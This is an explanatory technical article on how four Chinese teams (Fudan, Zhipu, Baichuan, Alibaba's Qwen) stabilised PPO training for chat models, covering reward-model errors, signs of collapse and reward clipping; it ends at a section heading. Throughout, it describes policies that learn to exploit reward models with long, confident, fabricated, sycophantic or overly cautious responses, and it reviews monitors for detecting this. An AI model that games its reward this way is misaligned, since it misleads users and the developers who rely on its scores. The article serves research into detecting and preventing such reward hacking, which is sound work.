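# How Chinese chat-model teams kept PPO training stable: the Fudan, Zhipu, Baichuan and Qwen reports

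## The four teams and the PPO training loop they used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Developers first fine-tune a model on example dialogues so that it can hold a conversation. The result is called the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would pick. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the SFT model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. For the first wave of chat models after ChatGPT, developers usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017 and that is designed to improve a model in many small steps.

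In early 2023, a team that wanted to copy this recipe had little published guidance. OpenAI had named PPO in its paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. But it had not released the technical details of its training, as the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2023) pointed out on 11 July, and no team in China had published a complete study of how to keep PPO stable. Over the next nine months, four Chinese teams described how they had kept it stable.

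### The teams

Most of the first team belonged to Fudan University's natural-language-processing group, and a few worked at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Their paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, July 2023), examines the components of PPO one by one. They tested their final recipe, PPO-max, on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B), but nearly all of the study concerns the 7B size. The week the paper was published, they began releasing code and trained models in a public repository, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023). *Delve into PPO*, a workshop version by Zheng, Dou and colleagues, appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December and won the workshop's best paper award.

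Two companies followed in September 2023, each with a long report on a family of models. Each report covers PPO in a page or less. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes 7B and 13B models that the start-up Baichuan trained from scratch, and applies PPO to the chat version of both. Several co-authors came from Peking University. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) covers models from 1.8B to 14B and includes a human evaluation of an RLHF version of the 14B model.

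Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University published last, in April 2024. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) described training 6B and 32B models for a free public chat service, with a reward model trained on 221,866 human comparisons. They complained that most open work on RLHF had used small models or had trained only a fraction of the weights. Their concerns were those of a team running a product, including whether the model still gave its own name correctly after training.

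### One prompt through the loop

All four teams ran essentially the same loop, with four models in memory:

- the **policy**, or actor, which is the chat model in training;
- the **reference model**, a frozen copy of the SFT model;
- the **reward model**, also frozen, which gives a whole response one score;
- the **critic**, or value model, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come.

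Given a prompt $x$, the policy writes a response $y$ one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before step $t$, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and $\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to that token. The response ends at step $T$.

Next the reward model reads the prompt and the finished response and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Its developers have trained it on pairs, by minimising

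$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters this formula. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 has no fixed meaning.

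From this score the loop deducts a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x),\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the reference model; and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty, on which the teams differed widely. In practice the training code estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens. Zheng and colleagues charge it token by token, which gives each token its own reward $r_t$:

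$$r_t = -\eta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(a_t|s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each token's reward includes a penalty for how far the model being trained departs from the reference model at that token, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. Hou and colleagues write the penalty once for the whole response, which gives the same total because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (September 2026 edition) still gives the token-by-token version as the usual one for PPO.

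The critic now has to turn one late score into a verdict on every token. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction of the reward still to come from state $s_t$. The temporal-difference (TD) error compares that prediction with the one it makes a token later:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor, often simply 1 for language models. A positive $\delta_t$ means that things look better after the token than they did before it. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up this error and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

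$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

$\hat{A}_t$ is the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than the critic expected. The sum stops at the end of the response. The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the immediate error counts, so the estimate is steady but reflects the critic's mistakes (high bias). At 1, the sum equals the reward earned from that token on, minus the critic's prediction, which avoids this bias but is noisy (high variance). Zheng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9 in all experiments except those on $\lambda$ itself.

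As an invented example, suppose the reward model gives a three-token response a score of 1, with $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and no KL penalty. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.4 before the third, and the value after the last token is 0. The TD errors are then 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6. Calculated from the last token backwards, the advantages are 0.6 for the third token, −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34 for the second, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.34 ≈ 0.41 for the first. The critic's prediction fell after the second token, but the final score was far enough above the critic's last prediction to give that token a positive advantage, so PPO will make it more likely.

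With advantages in hand, the loop updates the policy. PPO maximises the clipped objective

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses, $\rho_t$ is the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the sampled tokens. The clip function keeps $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Training raises the probability of a token with a positive advantage and lowers that of a token with a negative advantage, until the ratio passes $1+\epsilon$ or $1-\epsilon$ respectively and the token's gradient becomes zero. Yang and colleagues used $\epsilon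 = 0.1$, so a token with a positive advantage and a starting probability of 20% has zero gradient once its probability passes 22%.

The clip and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both keep the policy close to an earlier version of itself. The clip compares the policy with its state a few updates ago, which changes with every new batch. The policy can therefore stay within the clip at each step and still drift far from the starting model over thousands of steps. Only the KL penalty limits this drift, because it always compares the policy with the starting model.

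Finally the loop trains the critic, whose weights are $\phi$, to predict better next time, by minimising the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}}(\phi) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{R}_t)^2\big], \qquad \hat{R}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}\gamma^l r_{t+l}$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the reward that actually followed from token $t$ onward. KL deductions are part of $r_t$, so the critic learns to predict them as well. The updated policy then answers a new batch of prompts and the cycle repeats.

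Much of this training loop has since become optional. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the critic and compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt. Lambert writes that many developers have also stopped using the KL penalty as they have moved towards rewards based on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

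### Why the loop is fragile

PPO trains two of the four models, the policy and the critic, at the same time. It updates the policy using advantages computed from the critic's predictions, while the critic learns to predict the rewards of a policy that will change with the next update. If the critic is wrong, the policy moves in a wrong direction and produces text that the critic has been trained on even less. This is one reason Baichuan and Qwen trained the critic alone for a short time before they began updating the policy.

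Running four models also takes so much compute that testing dozens of settings on the full-size model is impractical. Hou and colleagues needed 8 or 16 servers with eight A100 processors each for two to three days to run PPO on a 32B model. Generating the responses usually took more than 80% of the training time.

PPO also has to spread a single score across every token in a response, and Zhipu's 32B SFT model wrote about 306 tokens per response on average. GAE carries the signal back only a limited distance. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 1$, an error at the last token reaches the token 20 places earlier with a weight of about 0.12, and the token 50 places earlier with a weight of about 0.005. An error at the end of a long response therefore has almost no direct effect on the updates for its opening tokens. Those updates depend on a critic that has already learned, from other responses,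 which openings tend to lead to high scores.

The weakest part of the PPO loop is probably the reward model. On Zhipu's own test pairs, the 6B reward model agreed with human annotators 59% of the time and the 32B model 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yang and colleagues at Baichuan report 81.5% accuracy when one response was significantly better than the other, but 61.1% when the difference was negligible. This matters because late in PPO training the policy mostly produces responses of similar quality, where the reward model is least reliable. At Alibaba, Bai and colleagues found their reward model right on 74.8% of pairs written by Qwen models without RLHF and on 69.7% of a set that included responses from Qwen models with RLHF. The two sets may differ in other ways, but the drop is consistent with PPO changing the text in ways that make the reward model less accurate.

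Random errors in a reward model would mostly slow training down, but systematic errors are worse because the policy can learn to exploit them. Zheng and colleagues found systematic errors in their own reward models. In response to a question about who Zou Kai is, one answer correctly introduced him as an Olympic champion gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988. The Chinese reward model gave a much higher score to a longer answer with the wrong birthplace, the wrong birth year and an invented career. The English reward model scored confident, false responses above ones that admitted to lacking information. Training against such reward models pushes the policy towards long, confident responses, which can lead to what the Fudan group calls pattern collapse.

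Accuracy on test pairs alone does not show whether a reward model is fit for PPO. The Fudan reward models were about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO did poorly when it started from the 200-step version.

### What kind of evidence each team offers

The four teams differ so much in what they tested that their reports can't be counted as four votes on how to run PPO.

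| Team | Published | Sizes trained with PPO | Policy learning rate | Support for its PPO settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan | July 2023 | mainly 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | training curves for many variants |
| Baichuan | September 2023 | 7B, 13B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | a list of settings |
| Qwen | September 2023 | 14B in the human evaluation | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | short remarks on a few choices |
| Zhipu | April 2024 | 6B, 32B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | one ablation, of its baseline |

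An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component and keeps the rest the same. Fudan ran ablations on reward scaling, clipping, penalties against drift, critic and policy initialization, and $\lambda$. For nearly all variants, though, the group compared training curves and not human ratings of the models' answers. Zheng and colleagues say that they put stability ahead of final performance, and that stability does not guarantee a better model. Their ablations are good evidence about what keeps a 7B run stable, but much weaker evidence about what improves its answers.

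Hou and colleagues tested one stabilizer, which subtracts the score of a stored reference response from the score of each new response. They trained the 32B model with and without it, keeping all other settings the same.

The Qwen remarks are harder to evaluate. Bai and colleagues write, for example, that sampling two responses per prompt worked better on their internal benchmarks, but they don't give the figures. They also limited sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, and found that reward rose faster than with no limit. But that reward is the reward model's score, which a policy can inflate without getting better.

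Baichuan's account lists only its settings, including gradient clipping at 0.5, a constant learning rate and 350 iterations. A run with these settings finished and produced two released chat models. We don't know whether other settings would have worked as well, though the tenfold spread in learning rates across the table suggests that quite a few would. No team tried another's rate, and batch sizes and reward scales also differed, so we can't use these results to rank the rates.

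### Chinese and English

Only Fudan set up the whole procedure in two languages. For English, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model from Meta's LLaMA-7B on 160,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. For Chinese, they started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of LLaMA-7B trained further on Chinese text, and hired professional annotators to label 39,000 pairs. The Chinese reward model was more accurate, but the two responses in a Chinese pair usually differed more in quality, which made the choice easier, so the result is weak evidence of a difference between the languages. The group compared its finished models with their SFT versions in both languages but ran the ablations mainly on a subset of the Chinese data.

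Zhipu concentrated on Chinese. Its annotators could mark a response as less helpful for grammatical errors or for switching unexpectedly between Chinese and English, so the reward model could learn to penalise such responses. Zhipu used 400 Chinese instructions for its human evaluation. Alibaba's team used 300, also in Chinese, although it had trained Qwen on a great deal of English. Baichuan sorted the prompts for its reward model into more than 200 narrow topic categories and does not report a split by language.

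None of the four teams tested whether a stabilizer works differently in Chinese and in English. It could, because response length and the KL penalty both add up over tokens, and a tokenizer may split the same sentence into more tokens in one language than in the other. The same value of $\eta$ may therefore not constrain the policy equally in both. Fudan's ablations are evidence about Chinese dialogue at 7B, and applying them to English requires an assumption, though a fairly natural one.

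### Fudan's experimental setup

Most of the tested claims come from Fudan, so its setup matters for interpreting them. Zheng and colleagues made their SFT model by training OpenChineseLLaMA for two epochs (full passes through the data) on a million filtered instruction samples, 600,000 of which were multi-turn conversations. The policy and reference models both started as copies of this SFT model. The critic started as a copy of the reward model, except in experiments that tested how to initialize the critic.

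The training prompts were 8,000 "harmless" queries, meant to teach the model to handle dangerous or offensive requests, and 20,000 "helpful" ones. In each round the policy answered 128 prompts, and the policy and critic then trained on batches of 32, so one pass over the responses took four updates. The ratio $\rho_t$ is exactly 1 in the first update because the policy has not changed since it generated the responses, so the clip can only take effect from the second. The critic's learning rate was 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about three times the policy's, and both rates rose to their full values over the first tenth of the steps.

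To save computing time, the group stopped training the variants once the curves showed enough to compare them, without training them to their best possible results. That is reasonable on a university budget, but a variant that looks stable in these plots might not stay stable in a longer run. The group saw some settings that were stable for a while and then began to drift.

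## Recognising a run that is collapsing

Collapse is easy to miss because training loss and reward, the two curves most people watch, can look normal throughout. Zheng and colleagues showed this with a run of vanilla PPO, without the stabilizers they tested later. The loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but when the group compared the policy's responses with those of the SFT model, neither people nor GPT-4 found that higher rewards meant better responses.

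The collapse did not show in the loss because the loss does not measure what people think of the responses. The policy's loss depends on the advantages, and the critic's loss depends on how well it predicts rewards. Both rely on the reward model's scores. If those scores are wrong, training can converge as smoothly on bad behaviour as on good. It may even converge more smoothly, since rewards are easier to predict when the policy gives every prompt the same kind of response.

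### Signs that tracked the failure

The Fudan group compared the training curves of good and bad policies to find better indicators. The KL divergence from the SFT model, the average length of responses and their perplexity all changed markedly when reward stopped matching human judgment. The distribution of reward scores also changed shape.

KL rose as the policy moved away from the SFT model. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the Fudan group found that the over-optimized policy's responses fell outside that range. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that reward grew roughly in line with the square root of KL. Where that relationship holds, a team can estimate the reward to expect at a given KL and treat any excess as suspicious. The relationship was weak at Fudan's smaller scale, so the group couldn't use this check.

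The collapsed policy's responses also became longer whatever the question, whereas a good policy might write more when a question needs it.

Perplexity fell, which needs more explanation because low perplexity is usually good news. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y|x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big)$$

If the policy gave every token in a response a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. At a probability of 0.8, it would be 1.25. During pretraining, developers measure perplexity on text that people wrote, so a low value means that the model predicts human writing well. In a PPO run, they measure it on the policy's own responses, so a low value means only that the policy gave high probability to the tokens it generated, as one would expect from a model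 repeating a template. Recovery is also harder when the policy always writes nearly the same thing, because PPO learns from the differences between better and worse samples.

To track the reward distribution, Zheng and colleagues scored responses to a random set of validation prompts at several points in training. The distribution kept the same shape while the run was stable and developed a long tail after the collapse. A histogram shows such a tail, but an average can hide it. If 95 responses score 1 and five score 11, the mean is 1.5, the same as if all 100 had scored 1.5.

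These signs can warn of a collapse but can't rank models. Zheng and colleagues could spot serious deviations quickly with such metrics, but found it hard to tell apart two policies of similar ability. They give no thresholds, and they picked the metrics by looking at runs whose outcome they already knew, so we don't know how often the same curves would raise a false alarm on a new run.

### Why the best checkpoint comes before the collapse

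Zheng and colleagues argue that the best model appears some time before the long tail does, because different prompts have different upper limits on reward. Once the policy gives the short correct answer to a question about the capital of France, it can gain little more reward, while a request for a story leaves more room to improve. As training continues, more prompts reach their limits, and the average reward can then keep rising only if the policy finds ways to score that have little to do with quality. These show up as a tail only after the useful gains have ended.

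The argument is plausible, but the group inferred it from the shape of the distributions and did not measure a limit for any prompt. Better support comes from work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on over-optimization, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises. They optimized against an imperfect reward model and judged the results with a stronger "gold" one. Past a certain point, further optimization reduced the gold score. The same happened with best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n doesn't train the policy, so PPO instability can't be the explanation, and a stable run can still over-optimize.

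### Errors in the reward model

That points to the reward model as the source of the problem. Fudan's Chinese reward model preferred the longer, invented biography of the gymnast Zou Kai. When Zheng and colleagues looked at the Chinese test pairs where the model disagreed most with the annotators, they found that it had preferred a notably longer response in every pair, usually one with some made-up facts.

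Their English example is less clear-cut. A user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi biscuit. One response asked for more information, including whether kleicha was an alcoholic drink. The other confidently described a porridge of rice and semolina. Annotators preferred the first response, but the reward model scored the second higher. Neither gave a usable recipe, so a model trained on such pairs might learn to prioritise sounding helpful.

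These extreme cases were chosen because the disagreement was large, so they are little evidence of how often the reward models were wrong. They still matter a great deal in PPO, which raises the probability of whatever scores highest instead of counting every pair equally, as a test set does. One pattern that is scored too highly on many prompts can do more damage than a large number of small, random errors.

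The same point may explain Fudan's result with a reward model from step 200 of its training. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, but PPO also uses the size of the difference, so two reward models with equal accuracy can give it quite different signals. Fudan also normally started the critic as a copy of the reward model, so an undertrained reward model could also have affected PPO by making the critic worse. Zheng and colleagues don't separate these two explanations, and their result shows only that accuracy was not enough to predict how PPO would go.

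If reward-model errors cause over-optimization, fresh human comparisons should reduce it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) supports this with simulations that used a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimization decreased as the researchers repeatedly trained a reward model and then a policy, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

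### Why the reported accuracies can't be ranked

It is tempting to line up the teams' reward models by accuracy: 65% for Zhipu's 32B model, 74.8% for Alibaba's on responses from Qwen models without RLHF, and up to 81.5% for Baichuan's. But each team used its own test set, and the result depends heavily on how different the two responses in a pair are. Yang and colleagues at Baichuan make this visible by reporting accuracy at five levels:

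| Annotators' judgment of the preferred response | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsure | 54.5% |
| Negligibly better | 61.1% |
| Slightly better | 70.2% |
| Better | 77.8% |
| Significantly better | 81.5% |

If each level had the same number of pairs, the model would score 69% overall. If 40% of the pairs were in the "unsure" row, 30% in the next, then 20%, 10% and none in the last, it would score 62%. With those proportions reversed, it would score 76%. The mix of pairs alone could therefore move the same model from below Zhipu's result to above Alibaba's.

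Hou and colleagues compare their 65% with about 64% for Meta's 70B reward model for Llama 2, and consider the figures comparable even though the test sets differ. Baichuan's table is a good reason to doubt that the figures are comparable. Zhipu drew its test pairs from the tasks in its human evaluation, where annotators called more than half of the comparisons ties, so its pairs may have been harder.

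The same caution applies to the gap between Fudan's Chinese and English reward models, since the Chinese pairs were easier to tell apart.

The most useful figure for someone running PPO is the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses sampled from the current policy. Alibaba's second test set comes closest to such a sample because it included responses from Qwen models after RLHF, and accuracy on it was five points lower.

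### Reading a log

In the following invented log, the SFT model's responses have a mean reward of 0, a mean length of 250 tokens and a perplexity of 3.8. KL is the total for a response, in nats (natural-log units). The win rate is against the SFT model and counts a tie as half a win, so 50% means no improvement.

| Step | Mean reward | KL from SFT | Length (tokens) | Perplexity | Human win rate |
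|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 2 | 265 | 3.6 | 53% |
| 400 | 0.9 | 5 | 290 | 3.3 | 58% |
| 600 | 1.3 | 8 | 300 | 3.1 | 61% |
| 800 | 1.9 | 19 | 390 | 2.2 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 41 | 520 | 1.5 | 38% |

Step 600 is the checkpoint to keep. Reward is the most misleading column, since choosing by it would mean keeping step 1,000, by far the worst model in the table. The win rate at step 800 could also mislead. A team that collected human ratings only at that step would find that its model beat the SFT model and might conclude that training was going well, even though the step 600 checkpoint was better.

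All the metrics changed faster between steps 600 and 800. From step 400 to 600, KL rose by 7.5 nats for each extra point of reward. It rose by about 18 nats per point over the next 200 steps and about 31 over the last 200. Some of the growth in KL came from longer responses, because the total is summed over tokens. But KL per token also rose, from about 0.027 at step 600 to 0.049 at step 800 and 0.079 at step 1,000, so the policy was changing how it wrote as well as writing longer responses.

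Human ratings alone might not have shown whether the run was getting worse. With 200 comparisons per checkpoint, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 5. The fall from 61% to 55% is well within the noise. A six-point fall would be fairly convincing with about 1,000 comparisons per checkpoint. Few teams can afford that many at every checkpoint, but they can use the automatic metrics to choose which checkpoints to test this way, in this case those from steps 400 to 800.

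The operator can't tell at step 600 that the run should stop there, because the warning doesn't appear until step 800. The operator can then go back to the step 600 checkpoint, but only if it was saved.

### Harmless lengthening and early noise

Longer responses alone do not mean a run is collapsing. Zheng and colleagues saw similar early changes in length and perplexity with all the methods they compared, including those that later proved stable. They suspected the changes reflected a bias in the reward model. Zhipu's 32B model also wrote longer responses after PPO, and annotators still preferred it to the SFT version.

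It is therefore useful to check whether the changes level off. In the invented log, length rises by 50 tokens in the first 600 steps, and this rise is slowing when the second, faster one begins. Reading some of the responses also helps. If the extra text answers more of the question, there is no reason to stop, but if every response ends with the same advice, that is a reason to investigate further. A slow, steady climb may also be a warning sign. One of Fudan's variants, which combined reward normalization with a tight clip, was stable for a while, but its metrics kept drifting upward, and the group inferred that it would also collapse in a longer run.

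Noise from the critic should fade as the critic improves, while the signs of collapse keep moving in one direction. At the start of training the critic's predictions are poor, so the advantages push the policy first one way and then another. Zheng and colleagues saw some early fluctuation with every strength of KL penalty they tried, and they interpret it as a period when training is mainly fitting the critic and the policy has no consistent direction. A jump in KL at step 20 that has reversed by step 60 is probably noise from the critic. If KL, length and perplexity are all still moving away from their SFT values hundreds of steps later, the critic is a much less likely explanation.

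### Which signals have held up since

Researchers still monitor KL closely because, as Lambert notes, a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. But later research has weakened the case for using KL to measure over-optimization, and several results from 2025 suggest that it can't be made into much more than a rough warning sign.

The shape of the KL curve seems more informative than its level. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that in experiments on Pythia, a family of small open models, KL rose quickly at first and then slowly in well-tuned runs with a KL constraint. In the invented log, by contrast, KL rises faster after step 600. The 6.9B Pythia model stayed stable with only a small KL, but the amount varied with model size, so a limit that suits one model may not suit another.

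In the same experiments, the KL between one policy and the next stayed bounded even in runs that eventually over-optimized, as one would expect from PPO's clip. A team that monitors only the size of its updates will therefore miss the policy's drift.

Relying on KL from the starting model can also lead to both false alarms and missed failures. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a policy that performed well despite a large KL, after the researchers fine-tuned its reward model not to overrate unfamiliar responses. With the ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, a large KL did go with poor performance. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), runs with a KL penalty over-optimized at smaller distances than runs with a method that estimates which responses the reward model can score reliably. KL is only a rough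 guide to what matters, which is whether the policy has left the region where the reward model works.

Some exploits barely raise the KL. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a sycophantic tone. If the SFT model opened one response in 100 with a compliment to the user, and the policy did so every time but otherwise wrote as before, the KL for a whole response would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is less than at the best checkpoint in the invented log.

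Monitoring response length can also miss a collapse. In recent work, responses that exploit the reward model are typically either padded or overly cautious. Refusals tend to be short, so a policy that has learned to refuse too much could collapse without its responses getting longer.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked for a signal inside the model, in the policy's final layer. They added up the absolute values of the numbers going into the layer, subtracted the same sum for the numbers coming out, and averaged the result over the response. This "energy loss" rose gradually during PPO in all the models they studied, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and rose much more in responses that exploited the reward model. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers the limit on how much a response can depend on its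 prompt. That fits pattern collapse well, since a template hardly depends on the prompt. But energy loss also rises in ordinary training, so an operator still has to decide how large a rise to treat as a warning.

A second signal comes closer to a usable threshold. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences and then looked at its internal representation $s$ of each response. They measured how far $s$ lay from the representations of SFT responses, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

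$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where SFT responses vary little. If the representations follow a normal distribution, the distance determines the probability that an SFT response would lie at least that far out. The researchers flag a response when this probability is below 1%, and use the share of flagged responses to measure how badly a run is over-optimizing. About 1% of ordinary SFT responses should exceed the limit by chance, so a rise to 10% or 20% would be easy to notice. They found the pattern across four models and 15 datasets and propose it as a signal for early stopping.

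The outliers did not appear in the representations of a standard reward model, so teams with reward models like Fudan's or Zhipu's would have to train a new one before they could use the signal. Both of these studies also used GPT-4 to identify hacked responses from common patterns. The results therefore show that the signals match GPT-4's labels for familiar kinds of hacking. An exploit that GPT-4 missed would be counted as normal.

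*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) instead trains a classifier on a model's internal activations to detect reward hacking. Its test models learned reward hacking from a dataset of examples rather than discovering it through PPO, so it is still unknown whether such a classifier would catch a collapsing PPO run.

Any of these signals may also become unreliable once developers use it to control training. The 2026 survey warns that developers often turn a diagnostic into a penalty or an early-stopping rule, which puts it under the same optimization pressure as the reward. A length penalty, for example, keeps responses short even if the policy is exploiting the reward model in another way, so a flat length curve is no longer reassuring. This is a good reason to keep some human ratings on held-out prompts that play no part in training, as *Deep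 Reinforcement Learning* also recommends.

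## Normalising and clipping rewards and advantages

Monitoring can reveal a collapse but not prevent it, so Zheng and colleagues at Fudan also tested changes to the training loop. They started by normalising and clipping rewards and advantages before PPO uses them. A reward model's scores have no fixed unit, and a few very high scores can dominate a batch. Those high scores are also the least trustworthy once the policy has begun to exploit the reward model.

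### Three ways to rescale the signal

Reward scaling divides each score by a running standard deviation $s$:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y)}{s}$$

Strictly, $s$ is the deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards, which suits tasks with a reward at every step. A chat response has only one score, so here $s$ is roughly the deviation of the scores seen so far. Dividing by $s$ changes only the unit, so if one response scored ten times as much as another, it still does after the division.

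Reward normalization with clipping also subtracts the mean $\bar{r}$, and then cuts off anything beyond a threshold $\delta$:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \bar{r}}{s},\, -\delta,\, \delta\Big)$$

This $\delta$ is a fixed setting, unrelated to the TD error $\delta_t$. In PPO-max, the mean and standard deviation come from a record of past rewards. The threshold determines how much of the reward model's information clipping preserves. If the normalised scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 3 would clip about 0.3% of them, while a threshold of 0.3 would clip about 76%.

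Advantage normalization with clipping applies the same steps later in the loop, after GAE has computed the advantages:

$$\tilde{A}_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\hat{A}_t - \mathrm{mean}(\hat{A})}{\mathrm{std}(\hat{A})},\, -\delta,\, \delta\Big)$$

Advantage normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of the current minibatch, which held 32 responses in Fudan's runs. A token's normalised advantage therefore depends partly on the other responses in the minibatch. Tokens in one response tend to have similar advantages, so the minibatch provides closer to 32 independent values than thousands. A standard deviation estimated from 32 normally distributed values is typically off by about 13%, which would make the size of the updates slightly uneven.

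### What steadied Fudan's runs

Scaling alone did not help. The training curves followed much the same pattern with and without it, although Engstrom and colleagues had reported in 2020 that it mattered in more traditional reinforcement-learning tasks. The Fudan paper is not entirely consistent on whether scaling helped. In the caption to the curves, Zheng and colleagues credit both scaling and clipping with some added stability, but in the text they conclude that scaling did not guide the policy properly and that training needed tighter constraints.

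A null result would be expected if the group used Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size, so multiplying every reward by the same number barely changes the policy's steps. Scaling also doesn't shrink outliers relative to the other scores. In the earlier batch, 95 responses score 1 and five score 11, with a standard deviation of about 2.18. Dividing by that gives scores of 0.46 and 5.05, so the five suspicious responses still score 11 times as much as the rest.

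Normalising and clipping the same batch has a much larger effect. The batch mean is 1.5, so the normalised scores are −0.23 and 4.36. Clipping at a threshold of 0.3 lowers the higher score to 0.3 and shrinks the gap between the two groups from 4.59 to 0.53, so an exploit that would have dominated the update now affects it only modestly.

A tight clip reduces the reward for moving towards an exploit, but the exploit still has the highest score in the batch, so PPO continues to make it more likely. This may be why tight clipping steadied training only for a time. The Fudan variant whose metrics kept drifting upward was the one with reward normalization and $\delta = 0.3$.

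Runs with different clipping thresholds had similar curves early in training. In the second half, runs with larger thresholds changed the policy more and reached higher rewards. Zheng and colleagues did not prefer those runs for their higher rewards, because rewards had already diverged from human judgment in their vanilla run. This also made tuning difficult, since finding the best threshold would have required human ratings for every candidate, and they could run only a limited number of trials. They advised using a relaxed clip on rewards and relying on another method, such as the KL penalty, to limit how far the policy moves.

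Some simple algebra supports this pairing. When all rewards lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the policy's average reward can exceed the starting model's by at most $2\delta$. The starting model pays no KL penalty. For a policy to do better than the starting model on reward minus penalty, its KL therefore has to satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{2\delta}{\eta}$$

With a penalty strength of $\eta = 0.1$, for example, the limit is 60 nats at a threshold of 3 and 6 nats at a threshold of 0.3. PPO can overshoot this limit because it only approximates the best policy, but a policy beyond the limit would score higher by returning to the starting model. If $\eta$ is zero, there is no limit, and a policy may drift any distance for a tiny gain in reward. PPO-max clips the reward before adding the penalty, so clipping never weakens the penalty.

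Dividing rewards by their standard deviation $s$ also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. If $s$ is 2.5, a reward of 2.5 becomes 1 while the penalty stays the same, so the policy behaves as if $\eta$ were 2.5 times larger. A team that sees a smaller KL after adding reward normalization may be seeing this effect, and should adjust $\eta$ before comparing runs with and without normalization.

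### Clipping advantages, and combining the operations

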